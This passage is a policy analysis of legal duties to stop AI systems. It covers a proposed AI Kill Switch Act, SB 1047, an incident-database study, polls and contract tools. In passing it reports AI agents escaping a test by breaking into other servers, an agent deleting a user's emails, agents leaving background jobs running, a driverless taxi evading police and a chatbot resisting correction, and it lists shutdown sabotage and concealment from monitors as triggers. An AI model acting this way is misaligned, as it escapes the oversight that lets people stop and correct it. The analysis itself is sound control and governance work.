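**What permits an order.** The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

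- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Anadolu Agency notes that the Hugging Face breach might not have triggered the power because it began in a test. The bill's definition of one kind of testing requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers.

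The June order fits even less well. Anthropic's model had answered people who phrased their requests cleverly, and nobody reported that it had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The sponsors' announcement presents the bill as a solution to both incidents, but the bill might not authorise an order in either. The emergency power also applies only after an incident has occurred, so a Secretary with strong evidence that one was about to happen could not use it. The bill would, however, allow the Justice Department to ask a court to act before a company breaks the rules.

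The order must be proportionate to the incident and may require anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company carries out the order because the bill gives officials no direct control over the company's servers.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order a measure, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated |
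| Preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that the order has taken effect | Company | As soon as practicable |
| Verify this by audit, operating data, inspection or other forensic review | Secretary | None stated |
| Ask for reconsideration, while the order stays in force | Company | 48 hours |
| Decide the request; silence counts as refusal | Secretary | 5 days |
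| Ask a federal appeals court to review the order | Company | 60 days from the order |

The Secretary must also report each order to Congress. Unlike Lutnick in June, the Secretary would have to explain the determination behind it.

A company that breaks the general rules, for example by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, would face fines of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, would quickly be ruined if it defied an order. A company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the fine out of revenue, but the Justice Department could also seek a court order against it. Companies would have 30 days to correct trivial breaches and technical defects without penalty.

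The bill would meet most of the five-part test for an enforceable duty, since it identifies the company, the act and the sanction, and has officials check the result. However, it does not expressly require a company to test its shutdown capability before an emergency, although the Secretary could add this by rule. It also sets no conditions for restarting a system, so a company that had repaired its model might have to negotiate its return, as Anthropic did.

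### SB 1047 and copies beyond the developer's control

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used computing power above a set amount. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them.

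That last condition mattered for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so critics feared that the original bill would make open release impossible. Legislators narrowed the definition to models under the developer's control. This made the duty feasible, but copies held by other people could keep running.

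SB 1047 would have partly made up for this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. An operator could then have stopped a large copy in a data centre even if the developer had no control over it, but not a smaller copy on someone's own machines.

The House bill does less to address open-weight copies. It covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or similar mechanism, so publishing a model for download may not qualify. The Secretary must consider how developers release their models when updating the definitions, but cannot give developers control over copies they no longer have. The bill also gives the Secretary no power over a cloud company that only rents out the machines on which someone else runs a copy.

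| | June 2026 export order | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a stop | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security | Developer, under its own safety plan |
| What permits it | National security; no specific finding disclosed | One of four kinds of incident | Conditions the developer sets in advance |
| Must the company already be able to stop? | No | Yes | Yes |
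| Does it cover models before release? | No | Only if the company already qualifies through another system | Yes, from the start of training |
| What happened to it | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the House bill's thresholds. A governor can also issue executive orders, but these generally direct state agencies. Requiring private companies to build a shutdown capability would normally take a statute.

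### Other proposals, and the law in force

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites legislation introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A pause would restrict what companies may build next, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, concerns systems they already run. Frazier warns that proposals for a kill switch leave unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill is clear about who would use the switch, but its definition of lost control leaves considerable room for interpretation about when its use would be justified.

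Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI systems when Perez surveyed the field in early October 2026. Both proposals will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. SB 1047 was vetoed and has no legal effect. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September.

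Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. That proportion is a rough guide to how common such rules are, because it depends on which instruments he selected. He also found gaps on coordination and restarting in all forty, a finding that does not depend on the proportion. American states mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

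### The case against a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers a government-mandated kill switch for information technology extremely dangerous if officials abuse it. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that it also raises free speech concerns, because AI models are a way of communicating. Lawmakers dropped a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010 partly over free speech. The June order gives his warning some support, since the government shut down a widely used product without publishing its evidence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials will now be able to do this whenever anyone reports a flaw.

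Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models. His bill has defined triggers, reports to Congress and court review, which the June order lacked. But the loss-of-control trigger sets no minimum amount of harm, so an official could try to apply it to an office agent, supplied by a covered company, that ignored its user's instructions and reorganised some files. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown in that case, but a court might take weeks or months to decide, and the order would normally stay in force until then.

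Other critics worry about those who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an order could disrupt businesses that have built a model into their daily work. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and lists reverting to an earlier version as one possible measure. The June withdrawal suggests that this could limit the disruption, since many users could fall back on Opus 4.8. It would help much less if the older version had the same fault that prompted the order.

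**Minimal compliance.** Thierer also predicts that companies would do just enough to satisfy the rules and stop competing on safety. Knight Capital's checklist review of its own controls was minimal in this way. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues by contrast that developers who can reliably shut down their agents will win customers who would not otherwise trust them. TechTarget reports that some customers already ask for shutdown clauses in their contracts with AI vendors. Whether Thierer or Beall is right may depend on whether the Secretary requires companies to demonstrate their shutdowns or only to describe them.

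Thierer doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The July breach supports his doubt, because it was over before OpenAI noticed it. The bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. An attack would usually be over before the Secretary heard of it, though an order could still prevent a second one.

American law does not govern systems that Chinese companies run in China, and Thierer argues that strict rules could put American developers at a disadvantage. adakonig makes a related argument about open-weight models, which have no central owner whom an official can call. If the government makes hosted models less dependable, some customers may move to models that nobody can switch off. Anthropic's tests give this objection some support. A Chinese model in those tests could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report,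 so withdrawing Fable 5 did not take that ability away from anyone willing to use a different model.

The sponsors do not answer this objection directly in their announcement. Their best reply is that the bill targets the most powerful commercial systems, whose operators can be within reach of American law even if their rivals are not. This defence is reasonable while hosted models have dangerous abilities that open-weight models lack. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, an order to the hosted model's developer will remove much less of the danger.

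## How often harmful AI systems are stopped

Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that in 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. It kept running or the harm ran its course. Most of the cases so far are unusual because somebody eventually halted the system. Knight's staff stopped its orders, Rite Aid switched off its cameras and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Stopping an AI system tends to produce the official orders and company reports needed to study a case in detail, so a collection of well-documented cases probably includes too many in which the system was stopped.

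### How Perez coded the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, where a nonprofit collects public reports of harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used a copy from May 2026 with 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding instructions and coded the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. The copy predates the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the Hugging Face breach.

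Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped.

Perez reviewed some incidents himself, including every disagreement between the two models about an autonomous system or a physical harm, and his own judgement decided those. For the rest, he accepted any answer on which both models agreed. If they disagreed, he applied six written rules, and if no rule fitted, he chose the answer that least favoured his argument, for example by counting a disputed stop as a stop. If all the disputed cases went the other way, the share with no stop would rise from 80% to about 86%.

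He registered this procedure publicly before applying it to the full set. By then he had looked at the models' disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, and he says this influenced the rules but not the findings.

### Who stopped the other 241

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
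| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

The built-in cut-off, which is closest to what people mean by a kill switch, was the rarest kind of stop. In the other 209 cases, an institution stopped the system. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts in 2016. American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro. Most of the court orders, 28 of 41, rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, rather than private claims such as breach of contract.

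The line between a stop and no stop is not always clear. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez coded this as no stop because the harm was already complete. But he coded Uber's similar decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. Some of the 972 systems may therefore have been switched off soon after the harm.

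### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and he recorded what was missing:

- **Legal or institutional authority (506 incidents).** The technical means existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else do so. American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew. The courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and neither did anyone else.
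- **Technology (126 incidents).** Someone would have had to build the means first. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. The hazard detection that could have stopped the car did not yet exist.

Whether authority or technology was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the economic harms, 90% of the societal harms and 83% of the informational harms, such as defamation. For physical harms the figure was only 20%, because the missing element was usually the technology.

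Autonomy also matters. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. This definition includes driverless cars and patrolling robots as well as the office agents described earlier. The next table combines his figures, with unused stops for each type of system calculated by subtracting his other counts from the totals.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
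|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Nobody stopped the system in 82 incidents involving agentic systems, though someone could have in 47 of them. In the other 35, no stop was available, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology. Missing technology therefore explains just over a third of the failures to stop agentic systems. Perez concludes that the means to stop such systems were usually missing, which is true of the 35 incidents but not of all 82.

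Incidents with unused stops or missing authority resemble missing accountability, because a way to stop the system existed. They make up 846 of the 972 incidents, or 87%. The other 126 resemble missing capability, though the match is loose because Perez did not ask whether anyone had a duty to stop the system. On these figures, cases like Rite Aid's are much more common than cases in which no working control existed.

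The figures are limited evidence about office agents like those from Replit and OpenClaw, because only 6 of the 30 agentic incidents with missing technology involved software agents. Of the rest, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and one involved another kind of system. Resistance to being stopped was rarer still, with two examples in 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

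Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm. Institutions may be warier of agentic systems, or these systems may be more dangerous, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How reliable the figures are

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If two coders each answered "no stop" 80% of the time without reading anything, they would both give that answer in 64% of incidents. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

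kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system. That implies chance agreement of about 63%, so reading the incidents could have raised the models' agreement by up to 37 percentage points and actually raised it by 17. For feasibility, kappa was 0.32, a gain of about 19 points out of a possible 59.

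Kappa can look low when one answer dominates, as "no stop" does here, so Perez recommends reading it alongside the raw agreement. This explanation is weaker for feasibility, where the answers were more evenly spread. The instructions also worked less well than in the last of three pilots, where kappa for what stopped the system reached 0.77.

The finding that most systems were not stopped is nevertheless fairly secure. Both models coded 677 incidents identically without any rule or correction from Perez, and 82.6% of those had no stop. The reasons why systems were not stopped are less certain. If an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might say that a stop was available, and another that the authority to require it was missing. The models split between "available but unused" and "possible but absent" in 273 of the 972 incidents. Disagreements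 only about authority do not affect the 87% figure, which includes both answers.

Two models can agree on how to code an incident and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had picked difficult incidents, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

A bigger weakness is in the coding instructions, where Perez told both models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing legal authority. He reasons that the main gaps are a duty to take the content down and a remedy that works across borders. But taking down a video does not stop the system that made it, and his instructions also state that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible. Someone who gave more weight to that problem could classify many of these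 cases as technical.

When Perez reversed 78 cases that he had settled with a version of this rule, the share with missing authority fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%, depending on how he reclassified them. But the rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the share with missing authority would fall to about 41%, and the share that resembles missing accountability would fall from 87% to about 61%. The rule appears in at least one model's explanation for 404 cases, and counting all of those as technical would lower the 87% to 45%. The claim that most failures to stop AI are legal or institutional therefore depends on treating a large share of the deepfake cases as legal problems.

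The rule has little effect on the results for physical harms and agentic systems, because it mostly applies to other cases. Those results have other weaknesses. Perez did not plan the breakdown by harm and autonomy before registering the study, and the models' classifications matched less often for how autonomous a system was than for what stopped it.

**Unreported incidents.** The database includes only publicly reported incidents. If an engineer switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, journalists usually have nothing to report. The database does include near harms, but it labels them inconsistently, so nobody can say how many there are. The 80% figure describes publicly known failures, and the share of all faulty AI systems halted in time could be much higher. Visible harms such as deepfakes are also more likely to reach the database than less visible failures inside companies.

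### What professionals know about halting AI

A poll can reach organisations whose AI systems have never made the news. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals worldwide. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

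ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that a further 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process.

The poll also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error:

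| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The board or executives | 28% |
| The chief information officer or chief technology officer | 18% |
| The chief information security officer | 13% |
| Don't know | 20% |

Organisations assign responsibility differently, so the variety of offices respondents named does not necessarily indicate confusion. The 20% who did not know who was responsible are more worrying. Even knowing who is responsible would not establish who has the authority to stop the system, since a board can be responsible for harm without being able to meet in time to prevent it.

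European respondents gave similar answers, although the EU AI Act will require many of their employers to be able to suspend high-risk systems. Of the 681 polled in February for ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026), 59% did not know how fast their organisation could halt a system and 21% said within half an hour. The Europeans were more likely to hold the board or an executive accountable (38%), but again 20% did not know who would be accountable.

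The ISACA poll cannot measure what organisations can do, because it asked individuals what they know. An auditor who answers "don't know" may work for a company where another team has a tested shutdown switch, and a manager who answers "within 60 minutes" may never have tried to stop a system. The results also count people rather than organisations, and "an AI system" could mean anything from a writing assistant to an agent with access to payments. An hour might be quick enough to stop a writing assistant but too slow for a payments agent, since Knight lost its money in 45 minutes. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits when organisations feel unprepared.

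The poll is better evidence about accountability. In an emergency, staff who do not know whether a shutdown process exists must first find out, which delays the decision. Some organisations also depend heavily on noticing a problem before they act. In the poll, 11% of respondents said that humans step in only when something alerts them to a possible issue, while 36% said that humans approve most AI actions beforehand.

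### What developers disclose about stopping their agents

Developers' documents offer more direct evidence of whether AI systems can be stopped. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that can carry out tasks autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

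Operators may also hesitate to use a documented stop because it halts too much. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who suspects one agent of sending wrong invoices would have to interrupt all the others too, which is a reason to wait for more evidence. Anthropic faced a similar problem on a larger scale when it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

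Other agents give the user few chances to intervene. Users who give a task to Perplexity's Comet, which operates a web browser, can't easily step in or redirect it until it finishes. Detection can also be difficult. For 12 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

The researchers did not test whether any of the stop controls worked. A documented stop may leave background jobs running, like those the OpenClaw agents set up, and some agents may have a stop that is not documented. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some products will have changed since December 2025.

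A company considering one of the four agents with no documented way to stop them would therefore have to ask the vendor how to halt it, then try the procedure before giving the agent important work.

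## Enforcing an oversight duty when the system cannot be stopped

A company that never tries its vendor's halt procedure may learn during an emergency that the procedure does not work. Its obvious defence is that a duty to stop an AI system cannot bind a company that has no means of stopping it, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Roman law recognised this principle, and philosophers express a similar idea as "ought implies can".

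The defence has some merit, because a fine cannot make anyone do what they are unable to do, and it seems unfair to punish them for failing. But a court that accepted the defence without limits would favour firms that had not built a reliable way to stop their systems, because only firms that had built one would risk a fine for using it too late.

### The choice to deploy

The usual reply is that the company broke its duty earlier, when it started using the system. Suppose a haulage firm sends out a lorry with no working brakes and the lorry hits a car. The driver could not have stopped, but the firm could have kept the lorry in the yard. Similarly, a company that cannot stop an AI system could usually have chosen not to use it or given it less to do.

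Under trading law, a firm can already be in breach before the emergency begins. The SEC dated Knight's breach from July 2011, more than a year before the morning when Knight's staff could not find the fault. The incident data also weaken the defence that a system could not be stopped. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle, though in some cases someone would first have had to build a way to stop the system.

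The reply depends on what the company knew, or should have found out, when it made its choice. A retailer can hardly claim surprise if the instructions for the service it rents contain no procedure for stopping it. OpenAI can more plausibly claim surprise about the previously unknown software flaws that its agents used to escape in July 2026. A system can also become harder to stop after launch, for example when an update removes a control or staff give an agent a new account. After each significant change, the organisation therefore has to check again that it can stop the system.

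Companies may also say they "cannot" stop a system when they mean that stopping it would be expensive. A bank can still switch off a lending model even if it would lose a day's revenue. The claim is harder to judge when a vendor controls the system or when people depend on the service.

### When the vendor controls the system

A bank that rents a lending model cannot shut down the vendor's servers, but it can stop acting on the model's scores. That is not enough when the vendor's system deals with customers directly, as it may in debt collection. Duffus and May report a survey in which banking professionals ranked collections as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of harm to customers, roughly 10 points ahead of lending. People in debt have less protection than other customers and are often in distress. If the vendor's AI is contacting them, the bank needs a way to make the vendor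 stop or to cut off the customer data.

Duffus and May recommend contract terms that would help the bank notice a problem:

- prompt notice of any incident;
- a view of the model and the data behind it;
- a duty on the vendor to pass on complaints that point to a fault in the AI;
- notice when the vendor changes the model.

If the bank signed a contract without asking for authority to halt the vendor's system, its inability to stop the system is partly its own doing.

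A small deployer, such as a credit union, may have asked for a system it can stop and been refused each time. The duty can still bind it, because it can choose to go without a system, but that choice will not make the product safer for the vendor's other customers. Enforcement therefore has to reach the vendor as well. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance the organisations that make AI products from the harm they cause, and make injured people less likely to recover anything. Rite Aid's contract with its first vendor included such a limit.

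The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, but it can move the provider's duties to a company with less control over the system. Perez points out that a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The firm that trained the model, and may still run it, then stops being the provider of that system. It owes the new provider information and "reasonably expected technical access", but the Act intends this help for showing that the system meets the rules before sale, rather than for stopping it. The new provider cannot easily plead impossibility, because it chose to rebrand the system. Before rebranding, it should get the original firm to promise a working halt, because the Act does not require the firm to give one.

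Agents make oversight duties harder to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know. A deployer that does not know which services an agent relies on cannot tell whose cooperation it would need to halt the agent.

### When people depend on the service

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, and the system starts ranking strokes too low. The service can switch it off, but with nothing to replace it, doing so could delay help for every caller and might cause more harm than leaving it on.

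One answer is that the service should have kept another way of ranking calls. This is less decisive than the reply about the lorry, because refusing to use the system can also harm callers. If the AI normally ranks calls better than people do, a rule that delayed its use until an equally good substitute existed would leave callers with worse care in the meantime.

Perez proposes a more modest duty, which would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running while an AI system is off, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Rules for each sector would set the minimum. American rules already require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to plan for emergencies and recovery, but Perez finds that none requires them to be able to deliver the service without AI.

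Duffus and May list several fallbacks, including manual processing, simple rules, a system with reduced functions and an alternative system. All of them cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Manual processing also depends on staff who remember how to do the work. If a hospital lets those staff leave, its AI system becomes harder to stop, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Blame on staff without control

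When nobody can stop a system in time, the easiest person to blame is often the employee using it. Elish (2019) described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* after studying several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

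*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that American judges regularly hold a human operator liable for accidents involving robots. Early in the history of cars and aircraft, people often attributed accidents to user error even when the steering had come off or the engine had failed. Blaming the operator protects the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, who may have been better able to prevent the accident.

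Crootof and colleagues argue that holding the operator responsible can be legitimate if the operator has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is a doctor who is free to reject a software recommendation. If the hospital gave that doctor only a few seconds for each recommendation, the doctor would not have enough time to make the final decision.

| Overseer | What the overseer had | What was missing |
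|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid store employee | Power to dismiss an alert | Information, because the alert usually left out the confidence score; training in comparing faces |
| Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her emails | Information and judgment | Power to stop the agent from her phone |
| OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June 2026 | Power to stop the run | Information about what the agents' message board meant |

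Before the incident in each row, someone else could have supplied what was missing. A regulator can therefore ask which of the four conditions the organisation failed to provide, and hold it responsible for that failure.

Vague oversight rules contribute to the problem. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses add a person to the process and expect the person's strengths to make up for them. The combination creates new problems, such as the need for a person to take over suddenly from a machine.

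Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state what the human overseer is for. An overseer who corrects individual decisions needs enough time for each case, while one who steps in when the whole system fails needs a working way to stop it and practice in using it. They suspect that many overseers do neither job and are there only to show that the organisation has done something.

Green (2021) studied 41 oversight policies and reaches a more radical conclusion, that they let vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. In one case he discusses, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, an explanation that leaves out the officials who chose to use the software.

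Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with a two-stage process called "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The justification would then have to be open to public review and receive democratic approval before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Like the lorry example, this would put responsibility on the leaders who decide to deploy.

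The proposal is limited to government, and private companies have no equivalent public approval process. Approval before adoption also does little about a system that changes afterwards, unless the agency has to justify it again. Some employees have a working stop and ignore it, so organisations still need rules for individual staff. Disciplining those employees is fair when the four conditions are met, and may be necessary for other staff to take the stop seriously.

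### The American government's duty to discontinue

The US government has applied a discontinuation duty to its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. The memorandum listed minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow them or stop using the AI.

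Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and applies to "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put them in place. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system if it cannot adequately reduce the system's risks.

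Like the order against Rite Aid, the duty concerns the use of a system, so the impossibility argument does not apply. An agency that cannot control a vendor's servers can still return the work to its staff.

The requirements for stop functions became weaker between the 2024 and 2025 memoranda. The 2024 memorandum required a fail-safe, a mechanism that limits the harm when something goes wrong, for certain decisions where a person could not practicably intervene at once. The 2025 memorandum requires one "when practicable", so an agency may argue that the fail-safe is impracticable. The duty to discontinue then matters more, because it may be the only remaining protection.

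An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground writes the argument about essential services into the policy. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, which makes exceptions harder to hide, but the officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system. Perez criticises many AI laws for a similar weakness that he calls a self-judging trigger, where the organisation under the duty decides whether the conditions for acting have arisen.

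The federal duty meets much of the five-part test. It names the agency, specifies an act and requires something the agency can do. Outsiders can learn about some uses from the AI inventories that agencies publish each year. However, the memorandum sets no fine, so enforcement depends on OMB and on pressure from Congress or the public. The number of waivers would also be an unreliable measure of compliance, because a low number could mean either that agencies follow the practices or that they have classified few systems as high-impact.

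Some companies impose a similar duty on themselves. Perez describes Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which requires the developer to remove an intended use from customer materials, fix the shortcoming or discontinue the system when evidence shows that the system is not fit for that use. Outsiders cannot generally enforce an internal standard, but its existence makes it harder for a company to argue that such a duty is unworkable.

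### Tools that work without a reliable stop

A regulator that cannot rely on a stop function can demand other safeguards. Some are compensating controls, which an organisation uses in place of a control it lacks. For example, a company that cannot reliably halt an agent might let it draft payments but not send them. Other safeguards, such as drills and certificates, help outsiders check whether the organisation has the controls it claims.

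| Tool | Who can check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment without a tested stop | A buyer or regulator, from the test results | The test covers one quiet system; a later update changes it |
| Permissions that expire | An auditor with access to the renewal records | Software renews them automatically, or the period is longer than the harm takes |
| Credential revocation | The outside services that accept the credentials | A service keeps honouring old access, or finishes work it has already accepted |
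| Contract terms | The other party to the contract | The vendor breaks its promise; injured outsiders often cannot enforce it |
| Manual fallback | An inspector who watches staff work without the system | Too few trained staff remain |
| Drills | An outside observer | Staff know the date; other companies in the chain do not take part |
| A named officer | A regulator, by comparing the job with the powers that go with it | The officer lacks power, information or time |
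| Certification | A regulator, from the evidence behind the signature | The person signing relies on a checklist |
| Liability | A court, after the harm | Victims cannot prove the cause, or nobody can pay |

Requiring a tested stop is the most direct answer to the impossibility argument, because the requirement applies while the organisation still has a choice. The test should measure how long stopping takes. Under Microsoft's standard, developers are asked to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each change would take to reach every place where the system runs. A buyer can compare those times with how quickly the harm would occur. Perez notes that the standard assumes this ability exists without requiring anyone to build it, so a buyer would still have to see the procedure work.

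The NCSC also recommends expiring permissions, but their effectiveness depends on how well the organisation decides whether to renew them. Perez makes the same point about proposed AI chips that would need periodic authorisation to keep running. Permissions that expire halfway through a task can also cause harm, so the organisation needs a safe state for that case too.

A compensating control should limit the same harm as the missing one. Better record-keeping would not make up for being unable to stop a payments agent, though it would help investigators afterwards. A regulator that accepts a substitute should also set an end date. Otherwise the organisation has no reason to build the missing control, and the exception becomes permanent.

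Naming an officer makes a quick decision more likely. Duffus and May observe that committees that share responsibility tend to stall when speed matters most. They also write that many banks cannot produce an up-to-date list of where they use AI, ranked by risk. An officer cannot answer for systems that nobody has listed, so the list has to come first. Without the list and the power to halt the systems on it, the officer becomes another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for systems they could not control.

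Certification and liability can support each other. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate based on a poor review, and he might have asked harder questions if he had expected a court to examine it. Connecticut will try a related idea between 2027 and 2030. Perez reports that the state may approve up to five independent organisations to verify whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Their evidence will be admissible in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in the state's own enforcement actions. Participation is voluntary, so developers with the weakest controls can opt out.

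Liability comes too late to limit the accident that triggers it. It gives companies a reason to prepare, and that reason is strongest when the harm is easy to trace and the company has money to lose. A wrongly rejected applicant may never learn that a model was at fault, and a bankrupt company such as Rite Aid has little to pay with. Liability also fails if the law lets a company shift the blame to its own operator.

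### Perez's proposals for new law

Perez would combine several of these tools in a two-layer law. The first layer is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system, and the second limits the damage when the attempt to stop it fails.

In the first layer, every company that controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the means to halt it there and use them when ordered. The regulator would not need its own switch. Before deployment, these companies would need a plan that binds them all, because usually no single company can stop the whole system. EU law already requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but the agreement does not have to cover an emergency halt.

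A public agency would also have emergency power over the companies that supply an agent's infrastructure, such as cloud operators, firms that host models and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. No law in force that he surveyed addresses them. The agency could order them to interrupt particular activity if this was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

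- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
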